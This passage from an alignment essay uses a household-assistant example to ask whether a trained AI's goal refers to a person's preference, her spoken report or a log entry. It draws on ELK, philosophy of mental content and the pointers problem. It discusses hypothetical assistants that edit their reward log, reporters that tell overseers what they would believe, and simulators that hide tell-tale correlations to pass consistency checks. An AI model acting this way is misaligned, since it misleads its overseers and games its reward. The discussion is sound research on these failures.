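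Theorem 5.1 determines the assistant's answers only in training. Mistakes in the labels rule out the fully honest policy, but policies other than simulating the whole log can still score as well as it does. If guests are the only source of learnable mistakes, one such policy is "answer truthfully, except say yes when guests are there". It and simulation of the whole log give different answers once someone unplugs the microphone.

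### What ten slips cost

One can put a figure on the advantage that mistakes give the record. Suppose that 10 of Maya's 1,000 labels are slips, so that the log is wrong about the room in 10 episodes. The hypothesis "the label is P with a 1% error rate" gives each of the 990 correct labels a probability of 0.99 and each slip a probability of 0.01. Its cost in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole set:

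990 × log₂(1/0.99) + 10 × log₂(1/0.01) = 14.4 + 66.4 ≈ 81 bits

The hypothesis "the label is S" gives every label probability 1, so it receives no penalty. Each bit of penalty halves a hypothesis's odds, so the slips multiply the odds against P by 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴. The learner that began with odds of 5 to 2 for P over S ends with odds of roughly 8 × 10²³ to 1 for S.

R falls in between if some errors happen before Maya speaks and others afterwards. For example, suppose she was polite about a bad room on six evenings, and the microphone recorded her words incorrectly on four others.

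| Hypothesis | Labels it gets wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The label is P, with a 1% error rate | 10 | 81 bits |
| The label is R, with a 0.4% error rate | 4 | 38 bits |
| The label is S | 0 | 0 bits |

The learner will choose P over S only if its prior favours P by more than 81 bits, or odds of about 10²⁴. Eighty-one bits is only about ten characters of plain text, so a learner that prefers short descriptions would still choose P if S took eleven more characters to describe than P.

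P's disadvantage grows with the data, however. At a steady error rate of 1%, it grows by about 0.081 bits per episode, or about 81,000 bits over a million episodes. It eventually outweighs any fixed preference for P if the errors continue at the same rate and the learner has access to something that predicts them.

That last condition matters because "the label is S" needs no extra bits only when the learner can look at the log. If the learner had to predict each label from the state of the room alone, and the slips were random, it could not predict the slips under any hypothesis. P and S would then both need the 81 bits, and they would remain tied.

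Christiano and colleagues agree that any systematic human mistake gives the human simulator an advantage, but they treat mistakes as the lesser problem. They argue that if training favoured the direct translator on perfect data, it would still do so on data with a sufficiently small number of mistakes, an allowance they call a "margin of error". In Maya's case, a learner with a 100-bit bias towards P would still favour P after 12 mistakes in 1,000 episodes, which reduce P's advantage by 94 bits, but not after 13.

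They also suggest ways to stay inside the margin:

- Penalise an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is better. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* contains the same proposal, which takes away the reward for copying arbitrary features of human answers.
- Train a second AI to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, so that people withhold judgement in doubtful cases.
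- Find the few examples that push the learner towards simulation, and check them again or discard them.
- Use learners that need less data. A reporter trained on 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, whereas a billion examples without a mistake would call for an error rate of about one in a billion.

These measures could plausibly remove most slips, but even removing all of them would only restore the tie, so P would gain no advantage. *A naive alignment strategy* also warns that under any scoring rule, even a gentler one, an AI could learn to do whatever scores well. It would then answer badly wherever people could not tell a good answer from a bad one.

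### Whether the value concept has to predict the labels

The fifth premise of the strawberry argument moves from prediction to goals. An AI that understands its training will predict the accidental press, but it won't necessarily want accidental presses.

Suppose the assistant predicts the labels with its world model, M, and keeps the variable it values, G, separate. Then

Pr(labels | M, G) = Pr(labels | M)

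whether G is P, R or S. M has to include Maya's politeness and the microphone's errors, but it includes them under all three bindings, so none of them pays extra. The prior odds therefore stay where they were, as with clean labels, and the 81 bits count only against bad models of the slips.

So the effect of a slip depends on how the AI is built.

| Kind of learner | What has to match the labels | Effect of predictable slips |
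|---|---|---|
| A classifier whose output serves as the goal | The value concept | They favour S over P |
| A question-answerer that earns points for its answers | The answers | They favour copying the evaluator's learnable mistakes |
| A world model with a separate value concept | The world model's predictions | None on the choice between P, R and S |

The vault AI contains the kind of classifier described in the first row. Its owners train a model to predict human judgements of the videos and then search for plans that this model rates highly. The strawberry argument applies fully to such a system. It establishes much less about a learner with a separate value concept, which is the situation in Theorem 5.2.

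Separating the two doesn't single out P, though. If the labels bear only on the world model, they provide no information about the goal, so the developers need a further assumption that connects them. They might assume that Maya is trying to report P and that slips happen in certain ways. But the labels fit equally well with the assumption that only the log counts and no slips occur. They even fit the assumption that Maya wants cold, badly lit rooms and almost always misreports her wishes. Any goal can fit the labels when paired with a suitable theory of errors. Allowing for errors has therefore added candidates, and only a prior over theories of errors excludes the silly ones.

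MIRI's list contains a reason to doubt the fifth premise too. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. The list also includes the claim that training on an exact loss function does not by itself produce an AI that pursues that function. If so, the banana peel shows what a well-trained AI will predict, but not what its goal will be. This should not reassure anyone who wanted the goal to be P, since it could equally be something nobody had considered.

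*Alignment By Default*, an essay on how AI might end up sharing human values without any special technique, accepts the fifth premise but proposes a possible exception. An AI trained only to predict the world may already have a simple internal representation of human values. A second learner could then use that representation to score well on human labels. If the labels are noisy enough, it may never discover that a model of how people produce the labels would score slightly better.

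This requires labels that are good enough to identify the values but too poor to reveal the labelling process, and the essay concedes that no such range may exist. It puts the chance of success by this route at 10–20%, assuming that the simple representation exists. Even that may be too high for labels like Maya's, because a world model that represents what she wants will probably also represent what she says about rooms. This second concept is just as available and fits spoken labels better.

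*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a language model during training how reliable its evaluator is, over a range of levels, and in use asks for behaviour that suits an "ideal" evaluator. Maya's designers could do the same by marking each episode with how frank she was and how well the microphone worked. The assistant could then learn to attribute slips to poor evaluation instead of learning them as part of the goal. But no training episode has an ideal evaluator, so when asked to suit one, the assistant might aim at P or at what an unusually frank Maya would say into an unusually good microphone. These differ whenever she is mistaken about the room.

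### Correcting the labels

The designers could also have an inspector correct all ten slips. P would then fit every label, while the original speech log would be wrong ten times, so the 81 bits would count against S. This is progress against one bad candidate. However, the labels would now come from a corrected file, so "the corrected file contains 'good'" and "the inspector would approve" would both fit all of them without extra bits. The correction adds a new last link to the chain, and the inspector becomes the evaluator in Friedl and colleagues' diagram.

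Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes three ways to teach an AI a goal about its environment, which helps show which changes of method would get round this problem. In *supervised learning*, a classifier learns to recognise success directly from observations, such as camera images of a finished bridge. Developers can add negative examples in which someone puts a television in front of the camera, but they can't think of every trick in advance. This gets worse if the classifier stays fixed while the rest of the system keeps learning, because the system will eventually find tricks that the classifier has never seen.

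*Model-utility learning* repairs the classifier by giving it the state of a world model as input instead of the camera image. Besides rejecting new tricks, the classifier can be adapted when the AI's world model changes. If new evidence leads the AI to revise its physics, the developers can retrain the classifier on the old examples, described in terms of the new model. *Human hypothesis evaluation* goes further by having people judge the AI's hypotheses about the goal, for instance by classifying imaginary cases in which nobody is labelling anything. The AI would have to explain its hypotheses in a form that people can understand, which is itself a large problem.

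Model-utility learning is the design that seems to suit Maya's assistant, but the fourth candidate, "someone recorded this and labelled it as a positive example", causes a problem for it. Labelling errors strengthen that candidate. If the training set contains ten wrong labels, P incurs a penalty of 81 bits and "labelled as positive" incurs none. If the inspector corrects the labels, neither candidate incurs a penalty. The staged episode with the recording of Maya's voice showed that negative examples cannot count against the fourth candidate either.

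A comment below Demski's post describes a version that would also guide action in new situations. The AI could learn the category of things that cause a person to include them among the positive examples. It could then create stimuli that would overwhelm a person's judgement if anyone were there to see them. This category fits slips, corrections and negative examples alike, since something caused a person to write each of them down. According to a reply in the same discussion, removing such failures seems to require changing the feedback process itself, even though it feels as if one should be able to just tell the system what mistake it is making.

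## What could make one cause the referent

Neither clean labels nor labels with slips show which variable Maya's assistant values. Its value concept might still refer to one of them if reference depends on something besides fit with the labels, such as what causes the concept, how it came about, or what the assistant does with it. Philosophers of mind have developed accounts based on each of these, mostly using animals as examples. The best known is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. A fly reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and the pattern triggers a state in the frog's brain. The *content* of that state is what it represents, which could be the fly or the retinal pattern.

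In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson calls this the *distality problem*. A *distal* cause is far from the state it produces, and a *proximal* cause is close to it. Even when everyone agrees that the state is about the fly, there is also a "vertical" problem of whether it represents the fly as food or as a small, dark, moving thing.

In Maya's house, P is the distal cause and S is the proximal one. Let G be the internal state that switches on when the assistant counts an outcome as good. If G switches on in training whenever the log shows "good", the chain is P → R → S → G.

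### Causes and correlations

On the *crude causal theory*, a state represents whatever causes it. P, R and S all cause G, so G would represent all three. The theory also leaves no room for mistakes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. If the microphone registers a cough as the word "good" and G switches on, the cough has caused G. Coughs are then part of what G represents, so G was not wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

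One obvious fix is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that this excludes a fox in fog from what a "dog" state represents, but not the retinal image of a dog, which is also present under normal conditions. In Maya's house, normal conditions would presumably mean that Maya is frank and the microphone works. Those conditions held in the 1,000 clean episodes, so the fix does not break the tie.

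Fodor's own solution was the *asymmetric dependency theory*. A state X means "dog" if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that dogs cause X.
- Anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round.
- This dependence holds at a single moment. It is not a matter of which connection came first.

Foxes set off the "dog" state because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still set it off if nobody mistook foxes for dogs.

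The theory gives the wrong answer for the assistant. Suppose the log is the assistant's only source of information. If Maya starts lying, right rooms no longer switch G on, but log entries still do. If the assistant stops reading the log, neither switches G on. The effect of P on G therefore depends on the effect of S on G, but not the reverse, so the theory implies that G refers to S. Fodor discussed the same difficulty for sensory images.

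The third condition rightly excludes the fact that the designers chose the log for its connection with Maya's wishes, even if log entries matter only because of that choice. This kind of history isn't enough to determine what a concept refers to. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell only because they already salivated at food, but their salivation does not mean "food".

Giving the assistant its thermometer and light sensor doesn't make P the referent either. Rooms can now affect G without the log, and the log can affect G without the other sensors, so there is no single connection that all the others depend on. The theory then assigns G no content. An engineer who switches G on directly adds another cause that depends on none of the others. The same objection applies to animals, since microelectrodes can stimulate their neurons directly.

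### Several routes to one cause

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that having several sensors can help determine which cause an internal state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain magnets that pull them down towards mud without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. Because the bacterium has only one way of detecting the mud, Dretske saw no principled way to decide whether its state had wrongly represented safe mud or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field.

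If an animal instead enters the same state whenever it sees or hears a rattlesnake, that state is no more about the sight than about the sound. The snake is their shared cause. In Maya's house, G can switch on in response to either a "good" in the log or a thermometer reading of 19 degrees together with a light sensor reading of one dim lamp. On this view, G is about the room being right, which explains both the log entry and the sensor readings.

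One objection is that G could represent "this log entry *or* those readings". Dretske answered that an animal able to learn new signs has no fixed list of them. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, which fixes the list. For an AI whose developers freeze its weights, the list is fixed when training ends. Garson defends Dretske by tying content to the mechanism's function, which is to respond to whatever signs it learns, rather than to the particular signs it has learned so far. That seems to answer Loewer, since the function does not change when learning stops.

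Every rival to the snake lies between the snake and the animal's state, but in Maya's case the thermometer's route to G bypasses the log. The thermometer's reading is still evidence about the log, because a right room causes both. Dretske allowed a state to indicate something that is not its cause, if the two have a common cause. So every sign of a right room also indicates that the log will show "good". If training recruited those signs because they helped to predict the labels, "the log will show 'good'" describes what they have in common at least as well as P does. Having several routes to G can stop it from referring to a momentary sensor reading, but not from referring to a later record that all the readings help to predict.

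### What training selected

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports a widespread view that causal and informational links are not enough to fix content, which is one reason philosophers also appeal to history. In *teleosemantics*, content depends on function, and function depends on past selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it, and a representation can be wrong in the same way.

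In Ruth Millikan's version, what a representation means depends on its *consumer*, the system that uses it. The frog's state guides its prey-catching system. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so the state means "frog food" rather than light or a retinal pattern.

Karen Neander's version focuses on the system that produces the state, the *producer*. A state R represents C if selection favoured the producer for making R in response to C. The frog's visual system cannot detect nutrition, so its state means "something small, dark and moving". Neander adds a means–end test to exclude the retinal pattern, since the system responds to the pattern as a means of responding to the object in front of the frog, and not the reverse.

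Training is a kind of selection too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, the error score that training minimises. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, but natural selection and training both keep what works. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies a related theory by Nicholas Shea, in which learning from feedback is one of the processes that can determine what counts as success for a system.

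Training seems to have selected for S rather than P, because reward followed S. Editing a log entry would have changed the weight update even if the room stayed the same, but changing the room would have had no effect on it unless the log changed too. Maya's comfort therefore affected the weights only through the log. This matters a great deal on Millikan's account, because the log entry played the role in shaping the assistant's weights that food played for the frog. So the theory that gives the frog's state a distal content seems to give G a proximal one.

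The case for P is that the log showed "good" *because* the room was right. P was a real cause of the reward and did not merely accompany it, as the heart's thumping accompanies its pumping. Neander's example of an antelope gene shows how common such causal chains are. The gene altered the antelope's haemoglobin, which increased its oxygen uptake. The antelope could then graze on higher ground, which improved its nutrition and its chances of breeding. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects, so the word "function" does not pick out one of them.

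Neander's means–end test might break the tie, but the result depends on what kind of state G is. If G is like a perception, the assistant responds to the log as a means of responding to the room, which favours P. If G is a goal, the order reverses, because warming the room was a means of getting Maya's report, which was a means of getting the log entry. A value concept directs action, so it is more like a goal, which favours S. But developers often train language models against a *reward model*, a separate network that stands in for human reviewers. The reward model's score comes after the log entry in the chain, so the same reasoning may favour the score over S.

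On balance, selection by training favours S over P. But there is a good objection to inferring content from benefit in this way. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined the kimu, creatures in which a mutation causes a pleasant brain state whenever they see red. They climb a hill each morning to enjoy the sunrise, and the mutation spread only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory the brain state means "no snorf here", but a kimu will walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red.

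The kimu example gives Maya's designers some hope. Even if reward followed S throughout training, as survival followed the absence of snorf, the assistant may still pursue the room itself. Similarly, people often want sex without wanting babies, although natural selection favoured having babies. Whether the assistant is like them depends on what training built into it, and the source of the reward does not determine that.

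G's function might also come from the designers' purposes. They installed the log to learn what Maya wants, and would withdraw an assistant they caught writing in it. Their purposes give G a job, as people give "%" the meaning "percent". But what they catch depends on what someone tells them, so their selection favours good reports at least as much as good rooms. Fodor also objected to explaining a learner's content by what its teacher meant, since the teacher's meaning would then need its own explanation. That matters less here, because nobody doubts that the designers have intentions. The larger worry is that the assistant could have the job of serving P and reliably do something else.

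Using history to settle what a concept refers to has a more general drawback, because systems with different histories can behave identically. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a physical duplicate of a person, formed by chance and with no past. On classical teleosemantics, its states have no content, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports that Shea also denies that a new Swampman would have settled content. Suppose a disk error produced a file with the same weights as the assistant. This duplicate would have no training history, but it would heat the same rooms and edit the same logs. A theory that treats the two differently may be right about reference, but the distinction would not help Maya.

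### A preference for natural referents

David Lewis argued in the 1980s that some properties are more *natural* than others because they mark real similarities between things. On his view, when several candidates fit the use of a word equally well, the word refers to the most natural one. So "green" means green, not "green until 2050 and blue afterwards". In Maya's case, this would rule out mixtures such as "P on weekdays and S at weekends", and probably the fourth candidate, "whatever the training set labelled good".

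It is less clear that naturalness favors P over S. A cool, dim room satisfies P on Monday and a warm, bright one satisfies it on Tuesday, and the two have only Maya's state of mind in common. S is a string of characters in a file. Lewis measured naturalness roughly by how briefly something can be defined in terms of fundamental physics, and S might well have the shorter definition. If psychology has natural categories of its own and wanting something is one of them, P is the more natural candidate.

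On Robert Rupert's *best test theory*, a mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind that sets it off most reliably. With the noisy figures used earlier, G would switch on in 86.5% of right rooms, 95% of the episodes in which Maya says "good", and every episode in which the log contains that word. By reliability alone, G would therefore refer to S. To exclude S, the theory has to rely on its restriction to natural kinds. That restriction lets Rupert exclude the retinal image of a dog, but "a room as Maya wants it" isn't obviously a natural kind either.

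Garson objects to a similar rule from Peter Schulte (2018), that a perceptual state represents its "most natural (least disjunctive) normal cause". Garson agrees that the rule gives the right answers but calls it ad hoc, because it doesn't follow from any deeper principle about content. Lewis has a better reply than Schulte, since Lewis's rule is meant to exclude deviant meanings for all words and thoughts, not just for perception. Sandgren, in *Thought and Talk in a Generous World*, doubts that having many candidate referents is a threat at all. That is easier to accept for a thousand cat-shaped lumps of matter that differ by a single hair than for P and S, which call for different actions.

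Lewis's rule also concerns what G means, and the assistant need not act on that meaning. It would tend to only if learning itself favours natural variables, which is a question about inductive bias.

### What the preference refers to

All these accounts assume that P is a definite feature of the world. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* questions this. Wentworth models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world in which most variables are latent. The person's values are a function u of the model's variables, X, and the person picks the action with the highest expected value, E[u(X)]. The person cares about u(X) itself, but the expectation is an estimate based on the little the person has seen.

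In one of Wentworth's examples, you pay someone to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If someone leaves the name off at the last minute, you may never find out, but you wanted it to be there. In another, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. The person ranks a world low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the AI concludes that killings should stay out of the news.

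Maya's belief about whether her preference is met adds another link to her chain, between P and R. Suppose she wants air that is safe to breathe, and the heater leaks carbon monoxide, which has no smell. She believes the room is fine and says so sincerely, not out of politeness, and the microphone records her correctly. An assistant whose value concept refers to her *belief* that her preference is met would still leave the heater alone.

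A person's choices cannot reveal the whole of u either. If u is a sum of terms, one for each variable, and a decision affects only the third variable, the person only has to compare values of the third term. Maya may care about the happiness of strangers whom her actions will never affect, and no record of her choices would show it.

The harder case is a latent variable that matches nothing in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are. If Maya keeps a lamp lit for her grandmother's ghost, an accurate world model has no variable for whether the ghost is pleased. The AI can adopt Maya's model, which is wrong about the world, or keep its own, in which part of P is undefined. Wentworth defines the pointers problem as finding which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent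 variables in a person's model, and saying what "correspond" means. Some cases look easy, such as trees, which form a repeating pattern that helps with prediction and that even an alien could notice.

A review printed with the post offers a formal answer. It keeps the person's original set of possible states fixed and gives every hypothesis about the world a map from its own states into that set. A state is as good as the one it maps to, so the person can be wrong about a lot and still have values that apply. The review doesn't resolve Maya's problem, where two hypotheses predict the same observations but map their states differently.

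Demski has since separated several problems that the ghost example combines. If Maya already knows how she would revise her values on learning that there are no ghosts, an AI could infer this and proceed. The case becomes hard only if she would not trust her revision. Demski's example of a mismatch between models is depression. People treat it as one hidden cause, but it may be a set of conditions that reinforce one another. An AI that models only the set shouldn't try to convince people that their depression has gone, and it shouldn't adopt their cruder model either.

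Wentworth suggests translating between the two models. Demski replies that a good translation may not exist, and prefers to judge from the perspective of the person being helped. On this view, the AI tracks depression well if that person believes its estimates correlate with the truth about depression, not merely with the person's own estimates. People can believe this of someone who understands depression better than they do, such as an excellent psychiatrist.

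This raises an objection to looking for a rule of correspondence at all. What to do when a valued thing turns out not to exist may depend on what the person wants, in which case nobody should impose an answer from outside. Maya might want the lamp kept lit out of respect, or might feel foolish and want it off. Wentworth answers that a general rule could still exist if it sometimes returned an error instead of a match. Maya would then have to be consulted only about the errors, which include the ghosts, so both positions leave that case to her.

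Even a perfect correspondence between a system's concept of happiness and the human one would not determine whether the system values happiness. An alien could come to understand exactly what people mean by happiness and not care about it at all.

### If there is no fact of the matter

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides theories of content by whether they rely on *information*, which concerns what causes a state, or *use*, which concerns what the state causes. He is interested in attributing *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting that something is the case, to AI systems. To avoid disputes about whether such systems have minds, he proposes a broader category that would include even a thermostat's goal of 70 degrees.

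How a concept is used seems to be the better guide to what a goal refers to. By a standard principle, a system wants p roughly when it acts in ways that would bring p about if its beliefs were true. The assistant's actions in training fit all three attributions, but the principle can still distinguish them if it also covers what the assistant would do in other situations. An assistant that would still heat the room if the log were left open wants something other than S, even if nobody has ever left the log open.

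But the assistant's dispositions may not all fit any one of the three variables. It might heat the room when Maya is at home, edit the log when she is out, and pester her when the boiler fails. Chalmers notes that use-based theories often leave content indeterminate, and that many philosophers now combine them with information. That may not help in Maya's case, because the training episodes carry equal information about all three variables.

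Some philosophers think the problem is general. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan holds that no current informational or teleological theory picks out content as fine-grained and determinate as people ordinarily assume. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports a similar objection to teleosemantics. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* agrees that existing accounts fail, but offers a new version of teleosemantics, based on explanation, that is meant to solve the problem. A sceptic could conclude that "G refers to P" only summarises how the assistant tends to act, and that no further fact could make it true.

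Most of the practical problem would remain if the sceptic were right. The assistant will still do something when Maya is out and it can edit the log, and what it does matters to her. But the sceptic can't say that an assistant that edits the log has misunderstood its goal. On the sceptic's view, it had no goal to misunderstand, because training left its behaviour in that situation to chance or to the learner's biases. We also couldn't expect a more intelligent assistant to correct itself on reflection, since it would not have made any error by its own standards.

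The sceptic would still find talk of goals useful. Nobody can list what an assistant would do in every possible house, but "it wants the room to be right" covers a vast number of cases in a few words. Chalmers defends attributing attitudes to AI systems partly because a purely algorithmic explanation may be hard to follow and may miss generalisations. If the assistant's dispositions do not yet support such a summary, its designers have no hidden referent to discover, but further training could still make one true.

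## Inductive biases that might favour the person

P, R and S fit Maya's 1,000 clean episodes equally well, and theories of reference do not clearly pick out P. The learner might still favour P, because every learning method favours some hypotheses over others that fit the same data. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers only training that favours no capable agent over another.

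### Shorter hypotheses

The most familiar candidate is a preference for simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model it as data compression. A learner pays, in bits, for a description of its hypothesis, and then pays again for whatever the hypothesis fails to predict about the labels. For N labels the expected cost is

L(p) + N × D(p)

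plus a constant that is the same for every hypothesis. L(p) is the length of hypothesis p, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits each label costs under p compared with the true probabilities. In the clean episodes D is zero for P, R and S, so only length counts, and more episodes don't change the ranking.

Christiano and colleagues' story of an AI that guards a diamond gives a reason to think that "the room is as Maya wants it" is shorter than "Maya will say that it is good". They model both the AI's predictor and its owners as *Bayes nets*, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the owners have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator, which translates the predictor's model of the world into the owners' terms, needs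 only a rule for each concept. For the diamond, it finds the point that contains one and checks which region that point is in. The human simulator, which answers as a person watching the video would, needs the owners' entire network and a method for drawing inferences in it. A penalty on length should therefore favour the translator.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends only on the people it simulates, but the translator's also depends on how much the predictor's variables differ from theirs, which has no obvious limit. Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The people in it see only how many cells are alive in each large square, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker and collide. To interpret a statement about an object, the translator has to store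 the object's exact pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern. The people's rules for how the object behaves grow more slowly, so if the objects are big enough, the simulator is shorter than the translator.

This comparison still assumes that the simulator has to build its model of people from nothing. An AI that predicts people for other reasons already has such a model, and *A naive alignment strategy* points out that it can reuse this machinery to predict their answers. Christiano's essay *A problem and three ideas* (2021) gives illustrative numbers, in which the world model takes a trillion bits. Given the world model, a component that predicts what a person would answer takes another 1,000 bits, and one that translates the world model into language takes 10,000. The translator, which is the honest component, is longer because it has to spell out what words mean,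 while the predictor can rely on the people in the world model, who already know. With these numbers, a learner whose only bias is towards shorter components starts with odds of 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ to 1 against the honest component.

So which of P and R is shorter can change during training, even when the labels stay the same. P may well be shorter while the assistant's world model contains little about people, but R may become shorter once that model covers Maya's manners and turns of phrase.

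Christiano's essay proposes a way to cancel the disadvantage. The learner specifies half of the world model and both components first, for N/2 + 11,000 bits, where N is the trillion. It then fills in the other half on the condition that the two components agree on the training questions. Most possible models of people would use language differently from the honest component. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ uses it the same way, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

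(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

That is the length of the dishonest component alone, so the best result is a tie. To break it, Christiano would add a second, more careful labelling process that catches errors in the first. A component that predicted the first process would then get those cases wrong. A component that predicted the second would get them right, but Christiano hopes it would be too long to compete. He calls the assumptions behind this step somewhat heroic.

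The arithmetic so far leaves out S, which may have the shortest description. Suppose the finished world model has a million variables. Specifying one takes about 20 bits, so if P, R and S each have their own variable, their descriptions are equally long. But the log is also one of the assistant's inputs. If there are eight input channels, specifying the log takes only 3 bits, and the 17-bit difference corresponds to odds of about 130,000 to 1 in favour of S. P could easily take more than 20 bits, since it may have no variable of its own and have to be constructed from temperature, light, the time of day and Maya's mood.

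The length of a hypothesis also depends on the language used to describe it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that any predictor has a simplicity bias under some measure of length. Maya's designers therefore learn little from the claim that networks prefer simple hypotheses until they know which hypotheses are short for their network.

### Penalties on computation

The designers might instead add their own penalty. Christiano and colleagues tried several in their 2021 report. In their method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a coherent situation, even an unlikely one, in which the strategy fails.

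One penalty applies to the computation time used by the reporter, the part of the vault AI that answers questions. The human simulator has to work through what a viewer would infer from the video, even to answer a single question, while the direct translator can look up conclusions the predictor has already reached. This advantage might grow as the AI gets larger, because a larger predictor does more inference that the translator can reuse.

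The breaker replies that the viewer's inferences may be easy. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to consult many of them for each question, while simulating a person takes the same amount of computation however large the predictor becomes. Some inferences, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, require too much computation to be feasible, but both reporters could fail on these. The builder would need training questions that take a lot of computation to answer by simulating a person but little to answer by looking things up. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a set exists, and they considered this approach more promising than a penalty on length.

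In Maya's house, though, a charge for time would favour S over both P and R whenever the log is there to read.

Another penalty discourages reading downstream variables by increasing with all the computation needed to produce the variables a reporter reads. A predictor that works forwards in time computes the theft of the diamond before it computes what the camera shows afterwards. The translator can therefore answer as soon as the theft has been simulated, but the human simulator also needs the video. The penalty includes the reporter's own computation, since a reporter could otherwise read only the earliest variables and recompute everything else without penalty.

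This would rank P first, R second and S last, as Maya's designers want, but only if "downstream" follows the order in which events happen. An assistant looking back on an evening reads the log first and infers the state of the room from it, so S is furthest upstream in the order of computation. Christiano and colleagues address this by giving the reporter the random numbers that drive the predictor's simulation instead of its finished results. The reporter then has to recompute each event from earlier ones, which takes more computation for later events.

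The penalty still has a counterexample, because what someone will believe can be settled before the facts are. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the owners are certain to think the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still open. The quickest reporter stops at the first proof that *either* the diamond is safe *or* the owners will believe it is, so here it would stop early and answer "safe". Similarly, if Maya always praises the room in front of dinner guests, the assistant can work out her verdict as soon as it knows that guests are coming, before it has worked out whether the boiler will hold.

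A further proposal compares the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose some plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which can corrupt the camera. The owners can see the repeated access but don't know why it matters. For these plans, the predictor assigns a probability of 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence of the diamond, independently of each other, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. The direct translator reports these probabilities. The human simulator answers as the owners would. They consider tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely beforehand, so when the diamond looks safe, they attribute this to each about half the time. Across many plans, the simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but hardly ever both, whereas independent reports would coincide about 6% of the time. This negative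 correlation distinguishes the simulator from the direct translator, and a penalty could target it.

A more elaborate simulator could search for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. This takes computation, because the simulator must identify where the owners' beliefs are systematically wrong. But it could use a rough intermediate model, perhaps twice the size of the owners', which would still need very little computation compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues regard this argument as far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might give the translator a lasting advantage.

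After publishing the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center invited proposals from the public. One proposal described in its *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. It considers two worlds that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both because it only uses the video. This seems a good test of whether a reporter uses anything upstream of the video, but an inaccurate reporter could still pass. It could vary its wording with the hidden facts while telling the owners what they would have believed.

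The breaker needs only a possible failure, so these counterexamples leave open how often the penalties would fail. But they do show that the designers could not count on the penalties without knowing more about the assistant's world model. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. The Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach to the vault, which tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone fakes the video.

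### Keeping the person out of the concept

The designers could forbid the concept from referring to a person's reactions. In Yudkowsky's strawberry case, the learner would have to find a direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the button, without going through its model of the person who presses the button or of the forces on the button. Relations that go through either would count as too complicated or too far downstream. The designers would then be excluding the report (R) and the sensor (S) by stipulation.

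Yudkowsky worries that a learner under pressure to fit the labels may find a very complicated property of the object that separates the cases unusually well, because it amounts to a description of what makes this person press the button. A convincing plastic strawberry would have the property too. For the assistant, the property could be as simple as the number of coats in the hall. Coats mean guests, and guests make Maya polite. A rule that counts a cold room as good whenever five coats are hanging up refers only to physical objects, but it encodes a fact about how she talks.

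Yudkowsky does not think this makes the approach hopeless, and lists several possible defences:

- The algorithm might recognise when an upstream variable starts to contain material that belongs downstream.
- Strong regularisation might push everything the system infers about the person into one part of the model.
- The designers might freeze the concept's complexity once it has learned "strawberry" well enough.
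- The causal model might be too coarse to hide such predicates without the designers noticing.

A cap on complexity has to be low enough to exclude the coats but high enough to include real features of what Maya wants, such as more light on evenings when she reads. The designers can't find the right level from the labels, because including either may improve the fit.

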